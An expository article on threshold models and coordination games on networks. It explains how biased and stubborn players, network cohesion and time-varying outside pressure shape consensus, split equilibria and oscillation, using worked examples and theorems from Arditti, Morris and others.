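# How biased or stubborn players affect consensus in threshold models on networks

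## Threshold rules, coordination games and what a bias does to them

In a threshold model, each member of a population chooses between two options and takes up an option once enough of the others have. Social scientists apply such models to the spread of new products, strikes, voting, migration, and conventions, where people gain from doing what those around them do. When the population forms a network, each member (a player) responds only to its neighbours, the players whose choices affect it. In the simplest version, all players are alike and care only about matching their neighbours. Real populations also include people who favour one option and people who never switch, and they are subject to outside parties, such as governments or advertisers, that push in one direction for years. These influences can determine which option everyone adopts or prevent the population from agreeing, and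 how strong they must be to do so depends on the shape of the network.

Schelling (1971), in *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, modelled people who move house when too few of their neighbours are of their own colour. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, generalised the idea to any either-or decision. His main example was a crowd on the edge of a riot. He defined a person's threshold as the number or share of others who must act before the benefits of joining them outweigh the drawbacks for that person.

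### One player and four neighbours

Ye, Zino and Cao (2026), in *Awareness in collective decision-making*, give American or British spelling in academic writing as an example of a harmless convention. An academic who regularly writes with four co-authors might want only to match as many of them as possible. Her state is +1 if she currently uses American spelling and −1 if she uses British. She chooses +1 when three or four co-authors use +1, and −1 when at most one does. If they are split evenly, neither spelling is better, and she keeps her current one.

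Now suppose that the journal she mostly writes for prefers American spelling (+1), and that she gives this preference as much weight as two co-authors. If one of her four co-authors uses American spelling, the two sides tie at three each. If two do, American spelling leads four to two and she adopts it. If the journal's preference had the weight of five co-authors, she would use American spelling even if none of her co-authors did.

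For the general rule, let W_ij be the weight of the link through which player j influences player i, with W_ij = 0 if there is no such influence. Weights are never negative, and influence can run one way: a student may copy a professor who takes no notice of the student. The total weight w_i is the sum of the weights of all links that influence player i, or simply the number of neighbours if every link counts 1. The bias h_i is a push on player i that does not depend on the neighbours, positive towards +1 and negative towards −1. When player i revises its state, it adds up

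Σ_j W_ij x_j + h_i

where x_j is the state of player j. It adopts +1 if the sum is positive and −1 if the sum is negative, and it keeps its current state if the sum is exactly zero. Arditti, Como and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Coordination of Linear Threshold Dynamics on Directed Weighted Networks*, use the rule in this form. They let the bias be common to all players or node-specific, meaning different from player to player, and constant or changing over time. It can stand for a private taste or for pressure from outside, and the mathematics treats the two alike.

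Morris (2000) handles ties differently in *Contagion*, which labels the two states 0 and 1 and lets an indifferent player choose 1, the counterpart of +1. For most parameter values no tie can occur, so the tie-breaking rule has no effect. But ties are common in small examples with whole-number biases, and there the rule can change the outcome.

### The payoff behind the rule

The rule also describes what a player would do in a coordination game, a game in which each player gains by matching its neighbours. The payoff is

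u_i = x_i (Σ_j W_ij x_j + h_i).

Player i's payoff is the total weight of its links to neighbours in the same state, minus the total weight of its links to neighbours in the other state, plus a bias term. The bias term is h_i if the player is in state +1 and −h_i if it is in state −1.

The threshold follows in a few lines. Call the sum in brackets S. State +1 pays S and state −1 pays −S, so +1 is better exactly when S is positive. Let w_i⁺ be the total weight of the neighbours in +1. The neighbours in −1 then have weight w_i − w_i⁺, so that

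S = w_i⁺ − (w_i − w_i⁺) + h_i = 2w_i⁺ − w_i + h_i.

This is positive when w_i⁺ > (w_i − h_i)/2. Dividing by w_i turns the condition into one on the weighted share of neighbours in +1, which must exceed the threshold

r_i = 1/2 − h_i/(2w_i).

With no bias, the threshold is one half and the player follows the majority. For a player with four neighbours whose links all have weight 1, a bias of 2 lowers the threshold to r_i = 1/2 − 2/8 = 1/4, so the player needs more than one neighbour in +1 to choose +1, as in the spelling example.

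| Bias h_i | Threshold r_i | Neighbours in +1 needed to adopt +1 | Tie when this many are in +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 9/8 | cannot happen | no tie |
| −2 | 3/4 | four | three |
| 0 | 1/2 | three or more | two |
| 1 | 3/8 | two or more | no tie |
| 2 | 1/4 | two or more | one |
| 3 | 1/8 | one or more | no tie |
| 4 | 0 | one or more | none |
| 5 | −1/8 | none needed | no tie |

The effect of a bias changes in steps as the bias grows. The actions of four neighbours can only add up to −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4, so every bias strictly between 0 and 2 has the same effect of breaking a two-two tie in favour of +1. With a bias of exactly 4, a player in −1 whose neighbours are all in −1 still faces a tie and stays there. Above 4, the threshold is negative, and the player adopts +1 at its next revision and keeps it for as long as the bias lasts.

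A player whose bias is larger in size than the total weight of its links keeps one state whatever its neighbours do, so stubbornness is an extreme form of bias. *On network games with coordinating and anti-coordinating agents* (Vanelli, 2019) proves that an unbiased player given one extra neighbour that never leaves +1, through a link of weight h_i, behaves exactly as if it had a bias of h_i instead. One can also delete the stubborn players from a network and give each of their neighbours a bias equal to the weight of its deleted neighbours in +1 minus the weight of those in −1. Theorems about biases therefore also apply to planted stubborn players. For example, if a player has four neighbours, each with a link of weight 1, and three of them never leave +1, deleting those three leaves it with one neighbour and a bias of 3. Since 3 is more than 1, that player is in effect stubborn too.

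Players with the same bias can have different thresholds. A bias of 2 makes a player with one neighbour stubborn, gives a player with four neighbours a threshold of 0.25, and lowers the threshold of a player with a hundred neighbours only from 0.50 to 0.49. For all players to share a threshold r, each player's bias must be proportional to their total weight, with h_i = (1 − 2r)w_i. This holds in models that build the advantage of +1 into every interaction. In the version of Ye and colleagues, matching a neighbour on −1 gives a payoff of 1 and matching on +1 gives 1 + α, so every player has a threshold of 1/(2 + α). A player with two neighbours in +1 and three in −1 is then willing to choose +1 once α reaches 1/2. However large α becomes, the threshold stays above zero, so this kind of advantage never makes a player stubborn. Results for a fixed bias and for an advantage in every interaction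 are easy to confuse, and a claim that "a small bias is enough" can be true of one and false of the other.

### Choices are not opinions

Another family of models represents opinions as numbers on a scale. In the basic version, each person repeatedly moves to the average of their neighbours' opinions. A person with one neighbour at +1 and three at −1 moves to −0.5, so the lone neighbour has some effect. Under the threshold rule with no bias, the same person chooses −1, as they would if all four neighbours were at −1.

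The difference matters most for stubborn players. Under plain averaging on a connected network, one person whose opinion never changes eventually draws everyone else to that opinion, provided nobody else is fixed. In a threshold model, a single stubborn player may move nobody, because one neighbour out of four is not enough to tip an unbiased player, so results on averaging do not carry over. People have both opinions and habits, and Ye and colleagues also study a coupled model in which the two develop together.

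### Equilibria and the groups that sustain them

A player's best response is the state with the highest payoff given what the neighbours are doing now. Choosing it is short-sighted, because the player ignores how others will react later. Ye and colleagues cite experimental social psychology to support the view that people typically choose this way. For the payoff above, the best response is given by the threshold rule, and at a tie both states are best responses.

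A pure Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, is a pattern of states in which no player would gain by changing alone. Changing state flips the sign of a player's payoff, so a pattern is an equilibrium exactly when no player's payoff is negative.

Players can reach consensus, meaning that they all share a state, on a state that none of them favours. Suppose every player has four neighbours and a bias of 2 towards +1. If all are in −1, each player's payoff is 4 − 2 = 2, and a player who moved alone to +1 would get −2. Nobody gains by moving alone, so this consensus is an equilibrium, even though each player would get 6 if all were in +1.

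Both states can also coexist, depending on how cohesive the groups in the network are. Morris calls a group p-cohesive if every member has at least a share p of its neighbours inside the group, so the member with the smallest share determines how cohesive the group is. On a long line where everyone interacts with their two immediate neighbours, a stretch of a thousand people is only 1/2-cohesive, because the person at each end has one neighbour outside it.

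In another of his examples, people live in a row of three-person regions. Each person has four neighbours: the other two people in the region and one person in each adjacent region. In a group made up of two adjacent regions, each of the six members has three neighbours inside the group and one outside, so the group is 3/4-cohesive. If these six are in −1 and everybody else is in +1, then without a bias the six stay in −1, because each has three neighbours in −1 and only one in +1. With a bias of 2 towards +1, each of them faces a tie and still stays. With any larger bias, all six switch to +1.

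In general, when all players have threshold r, a group in −1 can hold out against everyone else if it is (1 − r)-cohesive, and a group in +1 can do so if it is r-cohesive. In the example, r is 1/4, so the group in −1 needs cohesion of 3/4, which it just has. A bias towards +1 therefore makes it easier for small clusters of +1 to survive and harder for clusters of −1. A split equilibrium, with both states present, exists when some division of the population meets both requirements. If biases differ between players, the required share differs too, so one has to compare each member's links with that member's own threshold.

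### Why moves to +1 reinforce each other

The extra payoff that player i gets from +1 rather than −1 is 2(Σ_j W_ij x_j + h_i). When another player j moves from −1 to +1, this quantity changes by 4W_ij. Because weights are never negative, the move never makes +1 less attractive to player i, a property game theorists call supermodularity. The bias h_i changes how attractive +1 is to begin with, but not how player i reacts to the moves of others, since it does not appear in 4W_ij. Supermodularity therefore holds for any set of biases, including those that make players stubborn.

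Arditti and colleagues prove, for constant biases, that at least one equilibrium always exists and that players can reach one from any starting pattern. Much of the theory rests on this simple result. In the proof, players in −1 who strictly prefer +1 first move up, one after another, until none is left. Then players in +1 who strictly prefer −1 move down in the same way. A downward move never makes +1 more attractive to the others, so nobody who was content in −1 after the first stage later wants to move up. Each stage takes at most as many moves as there are players, and the final pattern is an equilibrium.

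An equilibrium may not exist if some players want to differ from their neighbours. Vanelli gives the smallest example, a two-player game in which one player wants to match and the other wants to differ. Whatever they do, one of them wants to change, so there is no equilibrium.

### One at a time, or all at once

The threshold rule doesn't specify when players revise their states, so Arditti and colleagues give each player an independent random clock, and a player revises when its clock ticks. The probability that two clocks tick at the same instant is zero, so changes come one at a time. The results hold even if some clocks run faster than others. With constant biases, the process ends in an equilibrium with probability one, because the random order of revisions will eventually contain a sequence like the two-stage one above.

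The alternative is simultaneous updating, in which all players respond in each period to the previous period's states. It suits populations that revise on fixed dates and is often easier to analyse, but it can produce cycles that don't reflect any player's preferences. Morris describes a line of players whose starting states alternate. Each player has two neighbours in the other state and switches to match them. Because all players switch at once, the pattern reverses every period.

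A bias does not always stop players from switching for ever. For example, six players form a ring, alternately in +1 and −1, and each has a bias of 1 towards +1. Each has two neighbours, so the threshold is 1/4. A player therefore chooses +1 if at least one neighbour is in +1, and −1 otherwise. Under simultaneous updating, every player still switches in every period. Under one-at-a-time updating, the same population always reaches consensus. If a player in −1 revises first, it switches to +1 and forms a run of three with its neighbours. Every player in the run has a neighbour in +1 and so never switches back, and the run spreads round the ring. The population ends in −1 only if all three players in +1 revise before any player in −1 that has a neighbour in +1. The probability of this is 1/2 × 2/5 × 1/3 = 1/15.

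Timing matters less for some other questions. Morris asks when a convention can spread from a finite group to an infinite population, and finds that the order of revisions makes no difference outside a borderline case, as long as players switch only to best responses and keep getting chances to revise. Timing does affect whether the population settles down, so a report of endless switching in a threshold model is hard to interpret without knowing the revision scheme.

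### The possible outcomes, and what "robust" means

A population that follows the threshold rule can end up in four ways:

- it agrees on either state, depending on where it starts, on the biases and on the order of revisions;
- it agrees on the favoured state wherever it starts;
- it splits into lasting groups, with both states present;
- it keeps switching and never settles.

In a seven-player example from Arditti and colleagues, the bias on one player is enough to produce three of these. Player 1 has a total weight of 3 and is the only one with a bias. Player 2 responds to player 1 alone, and each later player has at least two of its three links to players earlier in the sequence, so player 1's action can spread to all the others. If the bias stays strictly between −3 and 3, the population agrees on one of the two states and remains there. If it stays above 3, player 1 is stubborn and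 everyone ends in +1. If it can swing from below −3 to above 3, a suitable sequence of swings drives the whole population back and forth between the two consensus states without end. A lasting split, which is possible on Morris's row of regions, cannot occur on this network because any division leaves someone outnumbered by neighbours on the other side.

Outsiders seldom know the biases exactly, so the theory gives each player a lowest and a highest possible bias. Agreement is robust if the population reaches it for every combination of biases within those ranges, including combinations that push some players one way and some the other. In their main theorem, Arditti and colleagues also let the biases change within the ranges while the players are revising their choices. The seven-player network passes this stricter test when player 1's bias ranges from −2 to 1, so nobody who controls the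 bias within those limits can prevent permanent agreement. With a range from −3.1 to 3.1, the population still reaches consensus, but whoever controls the bias can break it up again. Robustness in this sense does not limit how long agreement takes or, where both kinds of consensus are possible, determine which one the population will reach.

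## Theorems for a constant bias on a fixed network

If nobody's bias changes over time, the players always settle into an equilibrium and stay there, so the possible final states are the network's equilibria. Arditti and colleagues consider consensus and lasting splits separately. The stubborn players alone determine which kinds of consensus are possible, and this is easy to check. Whether a lasting split is possible depends on the whole network and can be very hard to check.

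### Stubborn players and consensus

Suppose everyone is in +1. Player i's payoff is then w_i + h_i, which is negative only if h_i is below −w_i, meaning that player i is stubborn towards −1. Consensus on +1 is therefore an equilibrium exactly when no player is stubborn towards −1. By the same argument, consensus on −1 is an equilibrium exactly when no player is stubborn towards +1. This gives three cases:

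- if there are no stubborn players, both kinds of consensus are equilibria;
- if all stubborn players favour the same state, only consensus on that state is an equilibrium;
- if some players are stubborn towards +1 and others towards −1, neither is, and since at least one equilibrium always exists, the population must end in a split.

A single stubborn player in a population of a million is enough to rule out consensus on the opposite state, although the other 999,999 players may all keep that state. Strong biases that fall short of stubbornness don't rule out consensus on either state. For example, if everyone has a bias towards +1 equal to 99% of their total weight, a population that starts in −1 stays there.

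A player whose bias equals its total weight is not stubborn, because players keep their state at a tie. A bias of this size therefore does not rule out either consensus. The 2021 preprint by Arditti and colleagues is inconsistent on this point, since its main theorem requires biases strictly smaller than the total weights but several supporting results allow them to be equal. The version published in 2024 allows equality in the main theorem too. For example, the population in the seven-player network described earlier also reaches a lasting consensus when player 1's bias is exactly 3.

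The preprint shows that if no split equilibrium exists and every player's bias is strictly smaller than their total weight, a population that reaches a consensus stays in it, even if tied players sometimes switch.

### Indecomposable networks

To look for splits, divide the players into two non-empty camps, one in +1 and one in −1. A player wants to leave its camp if

(weight of its links to its own camp) + (its bias towards its own camp) < (weight of its links to the other camp).

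A player's bias towards its own camp is h_i if it is in the +1 camp and −h_i if it is in the −1 camp. A network is indecomposable for a given set of biases if every division contains at least one player who wants to leave its camp.

Arditti and colleagues prove that a network is indecomposable exactly when it has no split equilibrium. A player's payoff is the left side of the inequality minus the right side, so a player wants to leave exactly when its payoff is negative. In a split equilibrium no payoff is negative, so the two camps form a division that nobody wants to leave, and the network is not indecomposable. Conversely, suppose there is a division that nobody wants to leave. If one camp plays +1 and the other plays −1, no payoff is negative, so this pattern is a split equilibrium.

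Suppose, for example, that every player in a network has a link of weight 1 to every other player, which makes the network complete, and that all players have the same bias h. Any two players from opposite camps have the same neighbours apart from each other. If the states of these shared neighbours add up to S, the player in +1 has a payoff of S − 1 + h and the player in −1 has a payoff of −S − 1 − h. The two payoffs add up to −2, so at least one is negative, and that player wants to switch camps. A complete network is therefore indecomposable for every common bias.

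Together, the two results determine what kinds of equilibria a network has:

| Stubborn players | Indecomposable | Not indecomposable |
|---|---|---|
| None | both kinds of consensus | both kinds of consensus and at least one split |
| Only towards +1 | consensus on +1 | consensus on +1 and at least one split |
| Only towards −1 | consensus on −1 | consensus on −1 and at least one split |
| Towards both states | cannot happen | splits only |

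Ties also matter here, because they allow a network of two players to have a split equilibrium even when neither player is stubborn. Suppose that each player's link has weight 1, and that one player has a bias of exactly 1 towards +1 and the other a bias of exactly 1 towards −1. Neither is stubborn, and both kinds of consensus are equilibria. But if each player is in the state it favours, both face a tie and stay, so there is a split equilibrium too. Arditti and colleagues remark that a two-player network has a split equilibrium only if the players are stubborn in opposite directions, which this example shows is not quite true.

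### The link to cohesive groups

When all players have the same threshold r, a network is indecomposable exactly when it cannot be split into a group that is r-cohesive in Morris's sense and a remainder that is (1 − r)-cohesive. Morris assumes mutual links of equal weight, while Arditti and colleagues also cover one-way links, unequal weights and players with different thresholds.

Morris's own coexistence result concerns infinite networks. He defines the contagion threshold as the largest common threshold at which a state can spread from a finite group to the whole population. He proves that both states can coexist whenever the players' threshold lies between the contagion threshold and one minus the contagion threshold. The proof requires that the number of players within n steps of any player does not grow exponentially with n.

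On his row of three-person regions, the contagion threshold is 1/4, so coexistence is possible for thresholds between 1/4 and 3/4. Since everyone there has four neighbours, this corresponds to a common bias between −2 and 2. On a simple line, the contagion threshold is 1/2, and the two states can coexist only if the players have no bias.

### When only one equilibrium is left

Consensus on +1 is the only equilibrium if two conditions hold. At least one player must be stubborn towards +1, and no group of the other players may be able to hold out in −1 against everyone else. In symbols, every non-empty group R of players who are not stubborn towards +1 must contain a player i with

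(weight of i's links inside R) < (weight of i's links outside R) + h_i.

If all players have the same threshold r, this means that the players who are not stubborn towards +1 contain no (1 − r)-cohesive group.

We can test whether consensus on +1 is the only equilibrium without going through all these groups one by one. Everyone starts in −1, and the stubborn players move to +1. Any player who then strictly prefers +1 follows, and this continues until nobody else wants to move. Arditti and colleagues prove that this cascade ends in the lowest equilibrium, meaning that any player in +1 there is also in +1 in every other equilibrium. If the cascade reaches everyone, consensus on +1 is the only equilibrium. If it stops early, it has reached a split equilibrium. Each player moves at most once, so the test is quick even on a large network.

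### Two groups with one link between them

An example with two groups of five players each, A and B, shows how a common bias changes the list of equilibria. Within each group, everyone has a link to everyone else. A single link connects one player in A to one player in B, so these two players have five neighbours each and the other eight have four. All links are mutual and have weight 1. Every player has the same bias h ≥ 0 towards +1.

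In any equilibrium, all members of a group are in the same state. The argument for complete networks applies again. If two members of the same group are in different states, their payoffs add up to −2, apart from the effect of the connecting link. That link adds at most 1, so the sum is negative and one of the two wants to switch. The only four candidates for equilibrium are therefore the two kinds of consensus and the two patterns in which A is in one state and B in the other.

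Suppose A is in +1 and B is in −1. Nobody in A wants to switch, because the bias supports +1. In B, each of the four players without an outside link has a payoff of 4 − h. The player with the outside link has four neighbours in −1 and one in +1, so its payoff is 4 − 1 − h = 3 − h. The split is therefore an equilibrium if h is at most 3. The same holds if A and B swap states.

If everyone plays −1, the eight players with four neighbours get a payoff of 4 − h and the other two get 5 − h. This consensus is an equilibrium as long as h is at most 4. Consensus on +1 is an equilibrium for every h in the range.

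| Common bias h | A and B in different states | Everyone in −1 | Everyone in +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | equilibrium | equilibrium | equilibrium |
| Above 3, up to 4 | no | equilibrium | equilibrium |
| Above 4 | no | no | equilibrium |

A growing bias thus removes polarisation before it removes the disfavoured convention. When h = 3.5 and A starts in +1 and B in −1, the player in B with the outside link switches to +1. Each of its four neighbours in B then has one neighbour in +1 and three in −1, and switches too because 1 − 3 + 3.5 is positive. The whole population ends in +1. But if everyone starts in −1, nobody moves under the same bias.

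This order of events holds on any connected network where links are mutual and all players have the same total weight. In a split, some player in −1 must have a neighbour in +1, and that player gives up −1 at a lower bias than it would if all its neighbours were in −1.

If total weights differ, the order can be reversed. Suppose an eleventh player has only one neighbour, a player in A without an outside link. Once h exceeds 1, the eleventh player is stubborn and consensus on −1 is no longer an equilibrium. But the split between the groups, with the eleventh player on A's side, remains an equilibrium up to h = 3. If all eleven players start in −1 with h = 2.5, the eleventh switches to +1 and the other ten stay in −1.

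### A bias that creates a split

A bias on particular players can also create a split where none existed. Arditti and colleagues show this on a network of five players, with one-way influence and links of weight 1:

| Player | Is influenced by | Total weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3, 4, 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 1, 5 | 2 |
| 4 | 2, 5 | 2 |
| 5 | 2, 3, 4 | 3 |

Without a bias, this network is indecomposable. In any division, the smaller camp has one or two members. A player alone in its camp has no links inside it and wants to leave. In a camp of two, each member needs the other's influence to stay. The only pairs who influence each other are 2 and 4, 2 and 5, 3 and 5, and 4 and 5. Each pair includes player 2 or 5. That player has three links, at least two of which lead out of the camp, so it wants to leave.

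Suppose now that player 1 has a bias of 1 towards +1, and that players 1 and 3 are in +1 and the others in −1. Player 1's bias exactly offsets the influence of player 2, and player 3 has one neighbour in each state, so both face a tie and stay. Players 2 and 5 each have two neighbours in −1 and one in +1, and player 4 has both neighbours in −1, so these three stay as well. This is a split equilibrium, which the network did not have without the bias.

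This equilibrium depends on two ties, and the split would disappear if tied players moved to −1. Under Morris's rule, by which indifferent players choose +1, the split is even easier to reach. Starting from consensus on −1, player 1 moves to +1, player 3 follows, and the other three stay where they are. The split can also occur without ties. If player 1 has a bias of 2 and player 3 has a bias of 0.5, all five players strictly prefer the state they are in.

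Which players are biased matters more than how large the bias is. On the same network, a constant bias of 2 towards +1 on both player 2 and player 5 creates no split. Biases that create no split separately can also create one together. A bias of 1 towards −1 on player 2 leaves the network indecomposable, and so does a bias of 1 towards +1 on player 5. With both biases, there is a split equilibrium with players 4 and 5 in +1 and the others in −1.

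A split can occur even when all the biases point in the same direction. Suppose five players all have links to each other and all favour +1, but one has a bias of 5 and the others a bias of only 1. The first is stubborn and stays in +1. If the other four are all in −1, each has three neighbours in −1 and one in +1, and a bias of 1 is too weak to make up the difference. These four therefore stay in −1, although they all prefer +1. Replacing these biases with any common bias would make a split impossible, because the network is complete. *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games* (2026) reports that a split equilibrium can also arise when players have the same payoffs, agree on which convention is better, and differ only in their attitude to risk.

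### How much disturbance an equilibrium can withstand

The examples so far show whether an equilibrium exists at a given bias. *Robustness of Nash Equilibria in Network Games* (Arditti, Como and colleagues, 2020) instead measures how much payoffs must change to destroy one. Its margin of robustness is the size of the smallest change in payoffs that stops a pattern from being an equilibrium. The size of a change is the largest amount it adds to or takes from any player's payoff in any pattern.

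The margin is half the smallest loss that any player would suffer by changing state alone. The loss is halved because a disturbance can both lower the payoff of the current state and raise the payoff of the alternative. In the coordination game, a player who changes state flips the sign of its payoff and so loses twice that payoff. The margin of an equilibrium in this game is therefore the lowest payoff that any player receives.

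For consensus without a bias, player i's payoff is w_i, so the margin is the smallest total weight, or the smallest number of neighbours if every link counts 1. No other equilibrium of the unbiased game has a larger margin. In the example of groups A and B, the margin without a bias is 4 for consensus and 3 for the split. Consensus on −1 and the split survived up to these same values of h because adding a bias of h changes each player's payoff by exactly h. The margin also applies to biases that differ between players. The split survives any set of biases of size at most 3, even if they push players in different directions.

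The margin of consensus can be small even when most players are hard to move. If everyone has a hundred neighbours except one player, who has a single neighbour, the margin is 1. A disturbance slightly larger than 1 may cause only that player to switch.

A potential is a number for the whole population that changes by the same amount as a player's payoff whenever that player alone changes state. The coordination game has a potential if every link runs in both directions with the same weight. It equals the total weight of links between players in the same state, minus the total weight of links between players in different states, plus the sum of h_i x_i over all players. One might expect the equilibrium with the highest potential to be the most robust.

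Without a bias, the two kinds of consensus have both the highest potential and the largest margin. The 2020 paper shows that the two measures can rank equilibria differently in a game where seven players want to differ from their neighbours. One equilibrium has a potential of 6 and a margin of 0, and another has a potential of 4 and a margin of 1.

Node-specific biases can produce the same disagreement even when all players want to match. Suppose five players are all linked to each other. One has a bias of 3 towards −1, and the other four each have a bias of 1 towards +1. There are ten links, so consensus on +1 has a potential of 10 − 3 + 4 = 11 and consensus on −1 has a potential of 10 + 3 − 4 = 9. In consensus on +1, the lowest payoff is 4 − 3 = 1, for the player who favours −1. In consensus on −1, the lowest payoff is 4 − 1 = 3. Consensus on −1 can therefore withstand a disturbance three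 times as large, even though its potential is lower.

The margin also helps when some players want to differ from their neighbours, in which case an equilibrium may not exist. If each player who wants to match has at least as many neighbours who want to match as neighbours who don't, the matching players can agree on a state and keep it whatever the others do. If all links are also mutual, the whole population has an equilibrium.

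*On Signed Network Games with Binary Actions* (Vanelli, Arditti and colleagues, 2025) extends this result to one-way and weighted links and to players who want to match some neighbours and differ from others. An equilibrium in which the core of matching players agrees exists if the core is cohesive enough and the other players have an equilibrium among themselves once the core has agreed. The population can reach such an equilibrium from any starting pattern if the core is also indecomposable under every influence the others might exert, and the others can always settle whichever state the core agrees on.

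### The cost of checking every division

Indecomposability is defined over every division of the players into two camps. A network of n players has 2ⁿ − 2 such divisions, which is 30 for the five-player network, 1,022 for groups A and B, and more than a million billion for 50 players. For small or regular networks, a short argument like those above can replace checking them all, but no known fast method works for all networks.

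Without a bias and with links of weight 1, the question is whether a network can be divided into two parts so that every player has at least as many neighbours in its own part as in the other. Computer scientists call this the satisfactory partition problem. *The Satisfactory Partition Problem* (2020) notes that it is NP-complete, which means that a fast method for all networks would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method. The answer is simple for some families of networks. Complete networks and stars, in which one central player is everyone else's only neighbour, have no such division, but rings of four or more players and all other trees do. On a ring, the players at the edges of each part have one neighbour in each part, so the division has a margin of zero and any common bias destroys it.

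Deciding whether a split equilibrium exists is difficult only when there are no stubborn players. If there are stubborn players of both kinds, a split equilibrium always exists. If all of them favour +1, the cascade from consensus on −1 either reaches everyone, in which case there is no split, or stops at a split. Without stubborn players, the cascade never starts, so it can't show whether a split exists.

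When there is no bias and all links are mutual, another shortcut sometimes helps. *Structured Coordination Games on Planar Graphs* (McAlister, 2026) relates split equilibria to minimum cuts. A minimum cut divides the players into two camps with as few links between them as possible, and fast methods exist for finding one. If each camp has at least two members, the cut is also a split equilibrium. Groups A and B, with just one link between them, are an example. If the minimum cut separates only one player from the rest, a split equilibrium may still exist, because it only has to be a local minimum, meaning that moving any single player does not reduce the number of links between the camps. For networks that can be drawn without crossing links, McAlister describes these local minima through the boundary lines between the camps.

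A simulation that ends in a split proves that the network is not indecomposable. Simulations cannot prove that a split is impossible, because even if a million runs end in consensus, there may still be a split that the population rarely reaches.

### Which equilibrium the population reaches

A complete list of equilibria does not determine which one a population will reach. According to Arditti and colleagues, the probability of ending in +1 rather than −1 depends on the starting pattern, the network and the biases, and their theorems give no formula for it. The theorems do give the range of possible outcomes from a particular start. If all players who want to move up to +1 do so first, and those who want to move down go afterwards, the population ends in the highest equilibrium it can reach. The opposite order leads to the lowest. If the highest and lowest are the same, the population will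 reach that equilibrium regardless of the order in which players revise.

If they differ, the outcome depends on chance. In the earlier example of groups A and B with a common bias of 3.5, only the two kinds of consensus are equilibria. If one player with four neighbours starts in +1 and everyone else starts in −1, that player wants to switch to −1, but each of its neighbours wants to switch to +1. If a neighbour revises first, that neighbour and the player support each other and +1 spreads to everyone. All five are equally likely to revise first, so the population ends in +1 with probability 4/5. If a fair coin toss sets each player's starting state, a similar calculation gives a probability of only about 0.4% that the population ends in −1, even though consensus on −1 is an equilibrium.

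The number of equilibria can be very large on larger networks. *Behavioral alignment in social networks* (Xia, McAvoy and Su, 2025) analyses a chain of hubs, each with a number of followers who have no other neighbours. Followers always match their hub. If each hub has enough followers, they keep it in its state whatever the neighbouring hubs do, so every combination of hub states is an equilibrium. With ten hubs that have three followers each, and a fourth for each end hub, there are 42 players and 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equilibria for any common threshold from 2/5 to 3/5. Only two of these are consensuses. Without the followers, the ten hubs form a line, which has no split equilibrium unless the threshold is exactly 1/2.

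Xia and colleagues also simulated how often populations reach each equilibrium. Their networks had 30 players with four neighbours on average, everyone had a threshold of 0.37 in favour of the same state, and each player started in either state with equal probability. They ran 30 million simulations on each network. On every type of network they tested, populations reached consensus on the favoured state more often than any other equilibrium, even though many splits were also possible.

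Xia and colleagues found that network structure affected both the number of equilibria and the time needed to reach one, measured in changes of state. Networks in which a player's neighbours tend to be each other's neighbours had fewer equilibria, and their populations needed more changes to settle. Networks dominated by a few hubs also had fewer equilibria, but their populations settled after fewer changes. These results are for small populations with a common threshold, and Xia and colleagues leave the effect of differing thresholds largely to future work.

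## Theorems for a bias that changes over time, and the causes of oscillation

If the players' biases stay constant, one-at-a-time revision always ends in an equilibrium. But outside pressure seldom stays constant, since governments change their policies and advertising campaigns start and stop. Arditti and colleagues therefore let the bias of each player i vary in any way between a lower limit h_i⁻ and an upper limit h_i⁺, independently of the other players' biases. The players still revise one at a time, each using its bias at the moment its clock ticks. The theorems depend only on the limits, not on how the biases vary between them.

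### Testing a whole range of biases

A range contains infinitely many combinations of biases, but only one needs checking for each division of the players into two camps. Every player in the +1 camp has its highest allowed bias and every player in the −1 camp has its lowest, because this does most to hold the division together. As before, a player wants to leave if the weight of its links to its own camp, plus its bias towards that camp, is less than the weight of its links to the other camp. That bias is now h_i⁺ in the +1 camp and −h_i⁻ in the −1 camp.

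A network is indecomposable for the range if every division contains at least one player who wants to leave under these biases.

Arditti and colleagues prove that this condition holds exactly when no constant bias in the range allows a split equilibrium. If a split is an equilibrium under some allowed bias, raising the biases in the +1 camp to their upper limits and lowering those in the −1 camp to their lower limits leaves every player at least as content as before. Nobody wants to leave their camp, so the network fails the test. Conversely, if nobody wants to leave their camp under the test biases, the division is a split equilibrium under those biases. Testing a range therefore takes no more work than testing a single bias. For a network of five players, either test checks at most 30 divisions.

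A network can pass at both ends of a range of biases and still fail in between. In the five-player network described earlier, a bias of −1 on player 2 and a bias of 1 on player 5 create a split together but not separately. If player 2's bias varies from −1 to 0 and player 5's from 0 to 1, the network passes at the lower limits, where only player 2 has a bias, and at the upper limits, where only player 5 has one. But it fails for the range as a whole, because the range also allows both biases at once. If both biases vary from 0 to 2 instead, the network passes for the whole range, even though each bias can vary twice as much.

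Biases that differ between players can sustain a split even where a common bias cannot. Suppose 100 players all have links of weight 1 to each other. A constant common bias, such as a message sent to everyone, cannot create a split equilibrium on this network, however strong it is. But if 50 players have a bias of 1 and are in +1, and the other 50 have a bias of −1 and are in −1, each player has 49 neighbours in its own state and 50 in the other. Its bias makes up the difference, so it faces a tie and stays. An outsider who can target individuals can therefore maintain an even split with pushes of about 1% of each player's total weight.

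### When agreement is certain and when it lasts

If a network is not indecomposable for the range, some constant bias within the limits keeps the population split for ever once the split has formed. If the network is indecomposable for the range, the main theorem of Arditti and colleagues gives four results:

- The population reaches a consensus with probability one, whatever its starting pattern and however the biases move.
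- If no allowed bias makes any player stubborn, the population stays in the consensus it reaches.
- If some player is stubborn towards one state throughout the range, and no allowed bias makes anyone stubborn towards the other state, the population ends permanently in the favoured state.
- If the range allows stubbornness in both directions, there is a way of varying the biases that makes the population visit both kinds of consensus infinitely often.

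When the favoured state is +1, the condition in the third result is that h_i⁻ > w_i for at least one player and h_i⁻ ≥ −w_i for every player.

The last result is about what an outsider could do, and the same population settles permanently if the biases happen to stay small. The result also applies only when a single player can become stubborn in both directions. If one player could instead become stubborn towards +1 and a different player towards −1, the range would contain a combination of biases that makes both stubborn at once. Such a combination always creates a split equilibrium, so the network would not be indecomposable for the range. An outsider with this much influence over two players can therefore prevent agreement altogether.

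An outsider who can make every player stubborn in either direction can move the whole population back and forth on any network, so forced switching does not require an indecomposable network.

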